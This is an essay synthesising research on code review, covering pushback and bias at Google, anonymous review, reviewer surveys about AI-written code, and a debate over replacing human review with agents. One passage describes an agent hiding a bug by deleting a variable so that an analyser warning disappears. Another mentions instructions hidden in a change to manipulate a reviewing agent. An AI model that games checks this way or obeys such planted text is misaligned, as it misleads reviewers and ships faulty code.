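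There is less evidence of lost trust. A high rejection rate shows that many comments were unwanted, but not that developers had lost trust and were dismissing correct comments too. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* found that the quality of automated comments had little to do with whether projects accepted agents' changes. That would fit with people ignoring good and bad comments alike, but it is only indirect evidence.

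### When an agent clears the warnings first

A coding agent can run analysers and repair what they report before it opens a pull request. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that classifies warnings from SonarQube, a widely used analyser, and repairs the code. Analysers may suit agents better than human comments do, because they run on every change whether or not the author remembers earlier warnings. At Google, developers made fewer mistakes of one kind after Tricorder began to warn about them. An agent that doesn't learn this way may need the same warning every time, but an analyser can repeat it without taking up a colleague's time.

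An agent can clear a warning without fixing the bug behind it. Suppose an agent at the online shop writes code that calculates a refund fee but forgets to subtract it from the payment. The analyser warns that the variable holding the fee is unused. The agent could fix the bug by subtracting the fee, or hide it by deleting the variable. Either change removes the warning and leaves code that looks tidy to the reviewer.

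Clearing the warnings may also remove a useful sign of carelessness. Critique shows reviewers which warnings an author has ignored, and Google's researchers regard this as a form of accountability. A reviewer who sees several ignored warnings has reason to read the rest of the change more carefully. If an agent always clears them, a change that nobody has checked can look the same as one its author has thought through. How much reviewers rely on such signs is unknown.

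Agents' merged code still contains many problems that analysers can detect. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 22.7 percent of the analyser issues agents introduced remained in the latest version of the projects. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) examined ten large projects generated with the AI code editor Cursor. The analyser CodeScene reported 1,305 issues in them and SonarQube reported 3,193, so the count depends heavily on the tool. Without comparable figures for human code, these results don't show that agents do worse than people.

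*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran SonarQube on the code before and after each of 1,210 pull requests written by agents, to separate new issues from old ones, and divided the number of issues by the amount of code. These steps make the comparison between agents fairer, but the paper still doesn't compare agents with people.

A change that triggers no warnings may still break a project's own rules. For *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers planted 31 defects in pull requests and ran analysers with their standard settings. SonarQube's free edition supported the language of only nine of the defects, and it caught one of those in part. In one pull request, Pylint, another free tool, found all four broken function calls, while a dedicated checker reported one. None of the free tools came with the projects' own rules. Several accept custom rules, but somebody has to write them for each project.

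## Studies of pushback, politeness and reluctance to reject

A developer can dismiss an analyser's warning without offending anyone, but disagreeing with a reviewer is harder because the reviewer can hold up the change and the two may have to work together for years. Researchers at Google have measured how often code authors feel badly treated in review, and what happens when reviewers can't see who wrote the code. There is much less evidence about reviewers who approve code they have doubts about because objecting would be awkward.

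### How often authors felt it

For *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review*, Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) first interviewed 14 Google developers for an hour each. From the interviews they defined pushback as "the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict" while a reviewer is blocking a change. A firm refusal that the change's author considers fair is therefore not pushback.

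The researchers then surveyed Google's developers, and 606 authors answered questions about one of their own recent changes. They had deliberately chosen many reviews that ran long, so they weighted the answers to represent changes in general. They estimated that 2 percent of authors felt interpersonal conflict, 3 percent were frustrated, 5 percent thought the reviewer had withheld approval too long, 2 percent thought the reviewer had asked for too much, and 4 percent did not feel positive about submitting a similar change again.

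These figures are low for a single change, but developers write many changes. At the Google median of three changes a week, a developer writes 39 a quarter. If each has a 2 percent chance of conflict, independently of the others, the chance of at least one conflict in a quarter is 1 − 0.98³⁹, or about 55 percent. In the same survey, 57 percent of developers reported a bad experience with review at least once a quarter, though a "bad experience" could be a long delay rather than a conflict. Even so, 87 percent were at least moderately satisfied with the process.

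### Predicting pushback from logs

Egelman and colleagues also tested whether the company's logs could identify these reviews. They flagged a change when it fell in the top tenth for any of three signals.

| Signal | Median change | Flagged from |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of comments sent by the author or reviewers | 3 | 9 |
| Time reviewers spent working on the review | 4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Time the author spent working on the change between asking for review and merging | 13 minutes | 112 minutes |

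Both times count only activity, so a change that waits three days for a reviewer doesn't trip either signal.

| Share of authors who felt | No signal | All three signals |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 1% | 27% |
| Interpersonal conflict | 0% | 22% |
| Approval withheld too long | 4% | 27% |
| Too many changes requested | 1% | 16% |
| Negative about similar changes in future | 4% | 8% |
| At least one of these | 7% | 49% |

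The signals are informative, but most of the reviews they flagged were harmless. In the survey, only 10 percent of flagged changes involved conflict (precision). The signals flagged every case of conflict and 87 to 98 percent of cases of the other four feelings (recall).

The researchers acknowledge that recall would be lower across the whole company, because the survey included so few unflagged changes. It could be much lower. Each signal flags a tenth of all changes, so the three together leave at least 70 percent unflagged. If 4 percent of authors with unflagged changes felt that approval took too long, they make up at least 2.8 points of the 5 percent of all authors who felt that way, so the signals would miss more than half of such cases. The estimate is rough, because the 4 percent probably comes from only about five people. The high recall for conflict is more believable, since no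 author of an unflagged change reported any.

The number of rounds mattered most. Reviews that took a lot of reviewer and author time but had fewer than nine rounds of comments were no more likely to cause pushback than unflagged ones. When a review had many rounds and also took the reviewers a long time, the odds of frustration were 21 times those for an unflagged change, or 45 times if it took the author a long time too.

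So a reviewer at the online shop will probably annoy the author less by sending all 12 remarks about the refund code at once than by spreading them over nine rounds. The study can't show that sending them together would prevent the annoyance, because real disagreement also produces more rounds and could itself annoy the author.

Developers also volunteered 210 reviews that they considered bad examples. The most common complaints were excessive delays (68 reviews), excessive nitpicking (57), a long wait for the review to start (53) and confrontational comments (45). Authors often objected to a reviewer's personal taste in style or to requests that came without a reason. Developers may have been more willing to share a slow review than a humiliating one, so the ranking is not a reliable guide to which problems are most common.

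### Who receives more of it

*The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) reports that women at Google had 21 percent higher odds of pushback than men. Compared with White engineers, the odds were 54 percent higher for Black engineers, 42 percent higher for Asian engineers and 15 percent higher for Latino engineers. Older engineers had higher odds than younger ones.

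If a man had a 10 percent chance of pushback on a change, a woman with 21 percent higher odds would have a chance of about 11.8 percent. If a White engineer's chance were 10 percent, a Black engineer's would be about 14.6 percent. These differences are small for one change but would recur throughout a career.

Murphy-Hill and Cheng estimate that the excess pushback takes up more than 1,000 engineer hours a day at Google. According to a news story, *Google looks to reduce pushback bias in developers software code review*, this is about 4 percent of the time engineers spend responding to reviewers' comments.

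Murphy-Hill and Cheng interpret the differences through role congruity theory, which holds that people judge someone more harshly for not fitting their stereotype of the role. Their explanation is plausible, but a difference in odds doesn't establish the cause. Engineers in different groups may work on different code or with different reviewers, and statistical adjustment can account only for differences the company has recorded.

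### Hiding the author's name

Hiding the author's name might help if reviewers treat authors differently because of who they are. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* describes a 2019 test of this at Google by Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues. They built a browser extension that removed the author's name from Critique and from email. They invited engineers who reviewed often to volunteer, and randomly assigned about three quarters of the volunteers to review without seeing authors' names. In that group, 300 engineers reported on 5,217 reviews. In the comparison group, 95 reported on 1,935.

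After each approval, reviewers who had not been shown the author's name tried to guess it. In ordinary reviews, they were right 77 percent of the time, wrong 2 percent of the time and unsure in the rest. Most recognised the author from the part of the code or the kind of change, and others had already talked to the author about it. Google also has reviews by engineers certified in a programming language's conventions, who are assigned at random from a queue. In those, reviewers identified the author only 5 percent of the time.

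Hiding names made no significant difference to how long reviewers spent on each change. Both groups spent about 10 percent longer during the trial than before it, perhaps because they knew that researchers were watching. Even so, 55 percent of those who reviewed without names thought that the practice would slow them down if Google adopted it.

The researchers measured quality by how often Google later rolled back (undid) the changes. Changes that the anonymous group reviewed during the trial were as likely to be rolled back as those it reviewed before or after. Like reverts, rollbacks would reveal only a serious drop in quality.

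Authors felt no more fairly treated when reviewers did not know who they were. About 93 percent in both the anonymous and comparison groups said the review was about as fair as they had expected, or had no opinion. In reviews by certified engineers, however, 17 percent of authors in the comparison group felt treated more fairly than expected, against 6.5 percent in the anonymous group. The figure was 9.5 percent for reviews by engineers outside the trial, so the researchers concluded that reviewers in the comparison group had been unusually fair. Those reviewers could see the author's name and had to report on fairness after each review, which may have made them more careful.

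As Murphy-Hill and colleagues note, the trial did not test whether hiding names reduces bias. It would have been a weak test anyway, since in most ordinary reviews the reviewer knew who the author was even with the name hidden. Google continued to experiment with hiding names. *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) describes a version of Critique that replaces authors' names with animal names, and says the company hopes this will reduce the gaps in pushback.

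### Approving to avoid a quarrel

Too much politeness is harder to study than too little, because a reviewer who withholds an objection leaves no record of it. Almost all reviewed code at Google is eventually merged, so even a refusal usually appears in the logs as a delay.

Most of the direct evidence comes from reviewers' own accounts. After the anonymous trial, 65 of 198 reviewers said its main benefit was that they reviewed more thoroughly when they couldn't rely on the author's identity. Some felt freer to comment without considering the author's status. One admitted to being more willing to approve changes by people they trusted, "even if I don't fully understand the content of the change".

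The logs don't confirm that reviewers became more thorough, since the anonymous group spent no more time on each change than the comparison group. But extra care by a third of the reviewers might not show up in an average, especially since reviewers could usually guess the author.

Fear of conflict may also affect who reviews a change. Some developers told Egelman and colleagues in interviews that after pushback they had stopped sending changes to the reviewer involved or had avoided the project. Developers at Google usually choose their own reviewers, so a strict reviewer could end up with fewer changes to read. Egelman and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

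Friendship may also make reviewers lenient. Bosu and Carver (2013), in *Impact of Peer Code Review on Peer Impression Formation*, surveyed members of open source projects. Egelman and colleagues summarise the result as showing that review had a positive effect on friendship and on how participants judged one another's expertise, reliability and trustworthiness. This doesn't show that friends approve each other's faulty code.

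Project records show that acceptance depends partly on who the author is. A study by Baysal's team, cited by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, found that changes by more experienced authors were more likely to be accepted and spent less time in review. Reviewers may have deferred to these authors, or their code may have been better. A study of open source projects by Terrell's team, cited by Egelman and colleagues, found that women's contributions were accepted more often than men's overall. Among outsiders to a project, however, women whose gender was identifiable had a lower acceptance rate than men. Differences in code quality can't easily explain why the pattern reverses when reviewers can see the author's gender, so this is stronger evidence that identity matters.

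Turzo and Bosu found that comments scored lower when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. This could reflect politeness between colleagues or trust that the author had earned. Silent approvals rose at the company He and colleagues studied, but it is also unclear whether politeness was the cause, because reviewers there were short of time.

Open source developers may be less reluctant to reject changes. Egelman and colleagues cite interviews with 21 of them, in which Alami's team found that contributors considered rejection important for maintaining quality and the ability to handle it necessary for success. Egelman and colleagues also suspect that pushback is more common in open source than at Google.

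### When an agent wrote the code

An agent has no feelings to hurt and no seniority, so a reviewer might find its code easier to reject. Some surveyed developers report that authors take comments less personally when AI has written the code. But a colleague usually asked for the change and may be held responsible for it.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries with code review experience for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Most had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed AI had largely written. The researchers asked respondents how likely they were to accept different kinds of change without asking for more explanation if the automated tests passed.

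| Kind of change | Likely to accept if a person wrote it | Likely to accept if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests | 80% | 62% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

Reviewers were less willing to accept AI's work than people's in every category. The drop was largest for restructuring, where the reviewer depends on the author's assurance that nothing else has changed. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than the survey found, because the survey always asked about people's changes first and its question about AI put more emphasis on human explanation.

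Few respondents wanted to reject AI's work outright. If a newcomer sent a pull request that looked like careless AI output, 56 percent would ask for proof that the newcomer understood it. Only 13 percent would close pull requests that seemed to be unedited AI output. Projects' written policies are harsher. Another study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure in these policies. This difference may exist because respondents wanted to appear welcoming, or because the projects that write such policies receive the most unwanted code.

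Reviewers seem to be blunter about AI-written code. Of the 195 respondents who gave a substantive account of how their communication had changed, 28 percent described a more direct or less educational tone. One wrote, "AI reviews are purely transactional. I can be totally blunt." Bluntness could remove a reason for staying quiet about a bug, but it could also leave a junior developer who is trying to learn from the change without an explanation.

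Of the 128 respondents who gave usable answers about differences in effort, 57 percent said they put more into a review when the contributor had visibly made an effort, and 43 percent described strain or frustration when careless AI submissions left the work to them. One objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Seventeen percent said the standard should be the same however the code was produced.

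This may make some objections more personal. At the online shop, a reviewer who says that refunds round the wrong way is criticising the code, but one who asks whether the developer read the code before submitting it is criticising the developer. In the survey, 29 percent of the answers about communication described holding the submitter to account, for example by asking whether they understood the change and would maintain it. A reviewer who would readily tell Copilot that its code is wrong may hesitate to ask a senior colleague such questions.

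### Whether anyone has measured refusal

Rahman and colleagues recorded what reviewers said they would do, whereas other researchers have studied real decisions. For example, Yu and colleagues tracked approvals of agents' pull requests, and *On the Use of Agentic Coding* examined why projects had rejected some pull requests from agents. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 294 repositories by Afroz's team, which estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

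These studies directly measure rejection but not reluctance to reject. A project may merge fewer pull requests because maintainers have become stricter or because the submissions have become worse. Closing an agent's pull request may also be weak evidence of a reviewer's willingness to reject, since the developer can discard that attempt and ask the agent for another, whereas a colleague who spent a week on a change would lose that week's work. Researchers could identify reluctance only if they knew that a reviewer had seen a fault and approved the change anyway.

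Google's log signals would also need new cutoffs for agents' changes. An agent can answer nine batches of comments in an afternoon, so the number of rounds, the best signal in Egelman and colleagues' study, could flag many reviews that upset nobody. The signals could also miss a developer hurt by a single curt comment asking whether they had read their own change.

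## Surveys and interviews: what reviewers find hard, before and after coding agents

In 2015, researchers asked Microsoft developers what made code review difficult. In 2026, other researchers put similar questions to developers who now review a great deal of code written with AI. Both groups complained about large changes and code they struggled to understand.

### Microsoft in 2015

*Appendix to Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (Greiler, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the earlier study. The researchers spent about a week with each of four teams, interviewed 18 developers, and then sent a survey to 4,300, of whom 911 answered. Respondents ranked the challenges they faced, and higher ranks earned more points.

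| Challenge | Points |
|---|---|
| Getting feedback in good time | 1,944 |
| Size of the review | 1,406 |
| Managing time constraints | 1,250 |
| Understanding the code's purpose | 1,243 |
| Understanding the motivation for the change | 962 |
| Getting insightful feedback | 917 |
| Arguments over minor issues while serious ones go unnoticed | 883 |
| Understanding how the author implemented the change | 687 |

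Slow feedback, the top item, is mainly a complaint from change authors. For reviewers, the ranking probably understates how hard it is to understand a change, because the survey split that difficulty into three items. Together they have 2,892 points, far more than slow feedback. The total somewhat overstates the difficulty, since one person could rank all three, but Bacchelli and Bird's interviews had also pointed to understanding as the clearest difficulty.

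Reviewers relied mostly on the author for help. While reviewing, 59 percent often or always contacted the author, and 13 percent often or always used design documents. Only 26 percent said they wrote a description when preparing their own changes. One interviewee saw a weakness in relying on the author to explain a confusing change: "you're going to parrot back what they say".

Greiler and colleagues recommended that authors read their own changes first, keep them small, explain the motivation and run tests. They advised reviewers to set aside limited time, review often, start with the most important issues and use a checklist suited to the project. They advised companies to treat reviewing as part of the job and provide training, which only 8 percent of respondents had received, and to be careful about rewarding review activity, because developers may game the measure.

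The study did not test these recommendations, which come from developers' opinions and earlier research. The experiment by Baum and colleagues supports small changes, while Gonçalves and colleagues found little overall benefit from checklists. The recommendations can also conflict. For example, if a team always requires two approvals, developers may bundle several edits into one change to avoid waiting twice, which makes the change harder to review.

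### A large company in 2026

Newman and colleagues emailed their survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code at a company the paper does not name. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, so the two studies may describe the same company. The survey received 2,590 responses, but only people who had worked before AI-assisted coding answered questions about what had changed, and each of them saw only some of the questions. Most of the comparisons below are therefore based on about 300 answers each.

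| Problem | Met it at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| A poorly explained change took extra time | 34% | 42% | 25% |
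| The code was wrong in a way that was hard to notice | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The reviewer lacked the author's reasoning | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

Of the respondents, 71 percent said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this, because AI tools now dealt with small faults before a person saw the code. Others had no choice, including one with too much to read who said, "I need to pick what I'll focus on". A shift towards design can therefore mean that reviewers have stopped checking details that nobody else checks reliably.

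The 71 percent may also overstate how much reviews have changed, because developers may pay more attention to design as they gain experience, with or without AI. Nobody has checked whether these reviewers' comments changed. Bacchelli and Bird found very few comments about high-level problems, so a real shift should be easy to see in the comments.

Reviewers also see themselves as teaching less. Most (62 percent) agreed that review felt less like mentoring, while 19 percent disagreed. Half found it less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28 percent disagreed. One interviewee, whose comments went straight to the author's AI tool, said, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs". On whether review had become less valuable for keeping up with the codebase, 43 percent agreed and 38 percent disagreed. Reviewers may still learn from reading the code even when authors learn less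 from their comments.

### Using AI to keep up

Sixty-two percent of respondents had found it difficult to keep up with review over the previous six weeks, and 18 percent had not. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much reviewers used AI or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty. People who used AI to review had slightly more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16), probably because those with the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

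Yet 78 percent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent said it had made them faster. Both results can be true, because a reviewer who saves a quarter of the time on each change still spends 50 percent more time reviewing if the number of changes doubles. However, 54 percent said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. One interviewee described authors who introduced faults by following AI comments that looked sensible but were wrong.

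The practices developers rated most helpful were much like those in the 2016 report. When asked for their top two, apart from using AI tools, 27 percent chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, and 26 percent chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. Developers chose from practices they had used or seen, so the ranking favours common ones. Only 12 percent had experienced training or knowledge-sharing sessions, but 10 percent put these in their top two, so most of those who had experienced them valued them.

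### What changed from earlier research

Newman and colleagues also compared their results with older studies. They concluded that understanding a change, slow reviews, large changes and the effort of communicating remained problems, and that size and volume had become worse. They gave untested changes as an example of a problem that had eased, but their table shows no improvement, with 34 percent on both sides of the comparison.

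Descriptions are a better example, since respondents who said they now lacked context less often far outnumbered those who said they lacked it more often. This matters because so few developers wrote descriptions in 2015. But reviewers were no less likely to lack the author's reasoning, and poorly explained changes took them extra time more often than before. AI tools may write fluent descriptions of what changed without saying why, as some interviewees complained.

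The paper lists five problems as having no equivalent before AI: authors who don't take responsibility for their changes, unclear intent, subtly incorrect code, code that duplicates existing functions, and pressure to be productive. Most of these aren't entirely new. The 26 percent who said that subtly wrong code had become rarer must have seen it before, and Microsoft's developers already ranked time constraints third in 2015. The closest to a new problem is authors who can't explain their own code, but 26 percent said this too had become less common.

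All of these comparisons depend on memory, and some respondents were recalling practices from several years earlier. The response rate was 9 percent, or 6 percent counting only completed surveys. People frustrated with AI-written code may have been more likely to respond, while the busiest reviewers may not have had time. But respondents also said that authors ignored their concerns less often and respected their time more, which suggests they were not simply using the survey to complain.

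### What reviewers want before they trust an agent's change

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 people the same questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI. The survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* had the same number of respondents and countries, so the two papers probably report different parts of one questionnaire.

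Sixty-five percent of respondents initially trusted AI-written changes less than changes written by people, 24 percent trusted them equally and 11 percent trusted them more. When reviewing a person's change, 78 percent considered the author's track record. If the change was AI-written, 58 percent considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the tool, and only 32 percent considered the tool's reputation.

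| Reviewer's answer | Person's change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41% | 24% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases myself is enough to approve | 29% | 55% |
| If I can't verify one part in time, I ask for specific evidence | 45% | 29% |
| If I can't verify one part in time, I block the change | 19% | 44% |
| Unclear ownership would make me stop reviewing | 15% | 29% |

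Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect the tests of an AI-written change (65 percent, against 52 percent for a person's), but less likely to accept them as sufficient. These findings are consistent, because an agent that forgets refunds when it writes the online shop's rounding code may also forget them when it writes the tests, and then every test will pass. Running the tests can still be informative, but the reviewer has to think of refunds independently.

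Some respondents also wanted someone to be accountable for the code. When AI wrote the change, 34 percent counted a statement that the submitter could explain and maintain it among the most useful things to have in advance, compared with 16 percent when a person wrote it. About 13 percent said the same of a named maintenance owner in both cases.

These answers show what reviewers think they should do, and their behaviour may be less strict. Rahman and colleagues invited reviewers from AIDev, the same collection of agents' pull requests in which Yu and colleagues found approvals rising over time. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no detectable effect on which revisions the developers accepted, but they accepted more incorrect ones when the code was complex. Many reviewers also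 don't have time to reason through every critical case.

### Monperrus's case against human review

If people can't review agents' code properly, one response is to stop asking them to. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes three claims:

1. Agents can serve every goal of review, including finding defects and passing on knowledge, faster and more cheaply than people.
2. Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end, because people approve plausible code without real scrutiny and can't keep up with the volume.
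3. For routine changes, human review now costs more than it is worth, because agents leave fewer and fewer defects for a person to find.

Under this proposal, several independent agents would check each change. People would review a change only if an agent was uncertain about it, or if it was high-risk, involved new architecture or fell under regulation.

The first claim relies partly on Czerwonka and colleagues for the view that people rarely catch deep logical bugs, but their figures are shares of comments, which don't show how many bugs reviewers find. Monperrus also notes that agents went from resolving under 2 percent of reported GitHub problems to over 70 percent in about two years. This is strong evidence that agents can write working code, but a reviewer has to find faults that nobody has reported. The blog post *The End of Code Review?* (2026) describes more direct evidence, a benchmark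 in which review agents together handled about 40 percent of real review tasks. Newer models would probably do better, but the benchmark has no human score, so it can't show whether people would do worse.

The second claim is the strongest, though Monperrus supports the point about careless approval of agents' code with a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates coding agents. Better evidence has appeared since, including the growth in silent approvals that He and colleagues measured. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take a colleague 50 to 100 hours a week. One person can't review all of that carefully, but could still usefully read the riskiest tenth.

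For the third claim, Monperrus cites the Google study for the figure that developers spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, but the median and average times that study measured are 6.5 and 8 percent of a 40-hour week. The claim also depends on how many defects only a person would find, which Monperrus's paper doesn't estimate. If one in 100 of the online shop's 24-line changes contains a bug that the agents miss, and a person would catch half of these, a person would have to read 200 changes to catch one bug. That takes 24 hours at 200 lines an hour. If better agents missed a bug in only one change in 1,000, it would take 240 hours. Spending 24 hours per bug may be worthwhile for code that handles refunds, but 240 hours is hard to justify for most code.

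### Replies to Monperrus

Agents can check code only against what somebody has told them or written down. In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, a developer who runs several reviewing agents agrees that they inspect code better than a tired person does, but argues that people still have to decide what the code is for and answer for the result. The argument is good, though the post's main example is weak because it concerns agents checking facts in blog posts. Monperrus would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. But an agent without a shop's refund rules, for example, can't detect that it needs help, so only a person who knows the rules can recognise that the exception applies.

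On design, Monperrus replies that reviewers mostly comment on surface matters anyway, citing Bacchelli and Bird, and that separate architecture reviews are better for judging design. That was a fair reading of the evidence from 2013, but it is now out of date if the reviewers in the 2026 survey describe their work accurately.

Reviewing agents may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and suggests combining different models and using specialised ones for security. Monperrus also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to a reviewing agent inside a change, and that no complete defence exists.

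Another objection is that people who stop reviewing will lose the ability to judge the difficult cases left to them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that prolonged use of AI wears down the skills that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, but an experiment cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* is consistent with their argument. Coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code, and most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent. Monperrus expects agents to pass on knowledge by writing explanations, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that would be lost without review. Pair programming and mentoring would take up some of the time saved by ending review.

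Someone also has to be responsible for the faults that reviewers miss. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding agents with their providers' terms. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while its documentation describes a product that evaluates them and records an approval. A customer could therefore be answerable for code that no person had read. But Farrag and Saber note that a human approval has never recorded what the approver understood, so requiring one doesn't guarantee that anybody can answer for the code.

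*Who Finishes the Job?* found that 4.5 percent of agents' merged changes needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for people's changes. Information available at merge time, such as a change's size and review activity, barely helped predict which changes would need a fix, so the paper concludes that someone has to read the code. This is a good argument for review, but it doesn't show that the reviewer has to be a person.

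Organisations have made different choices about human review. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code, while the Debian open source project's guidelines require human review of every change. *Who Approved This?* (2026) reports that at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reviewing agents comment on nearly all internal pull requests but do not approve them.
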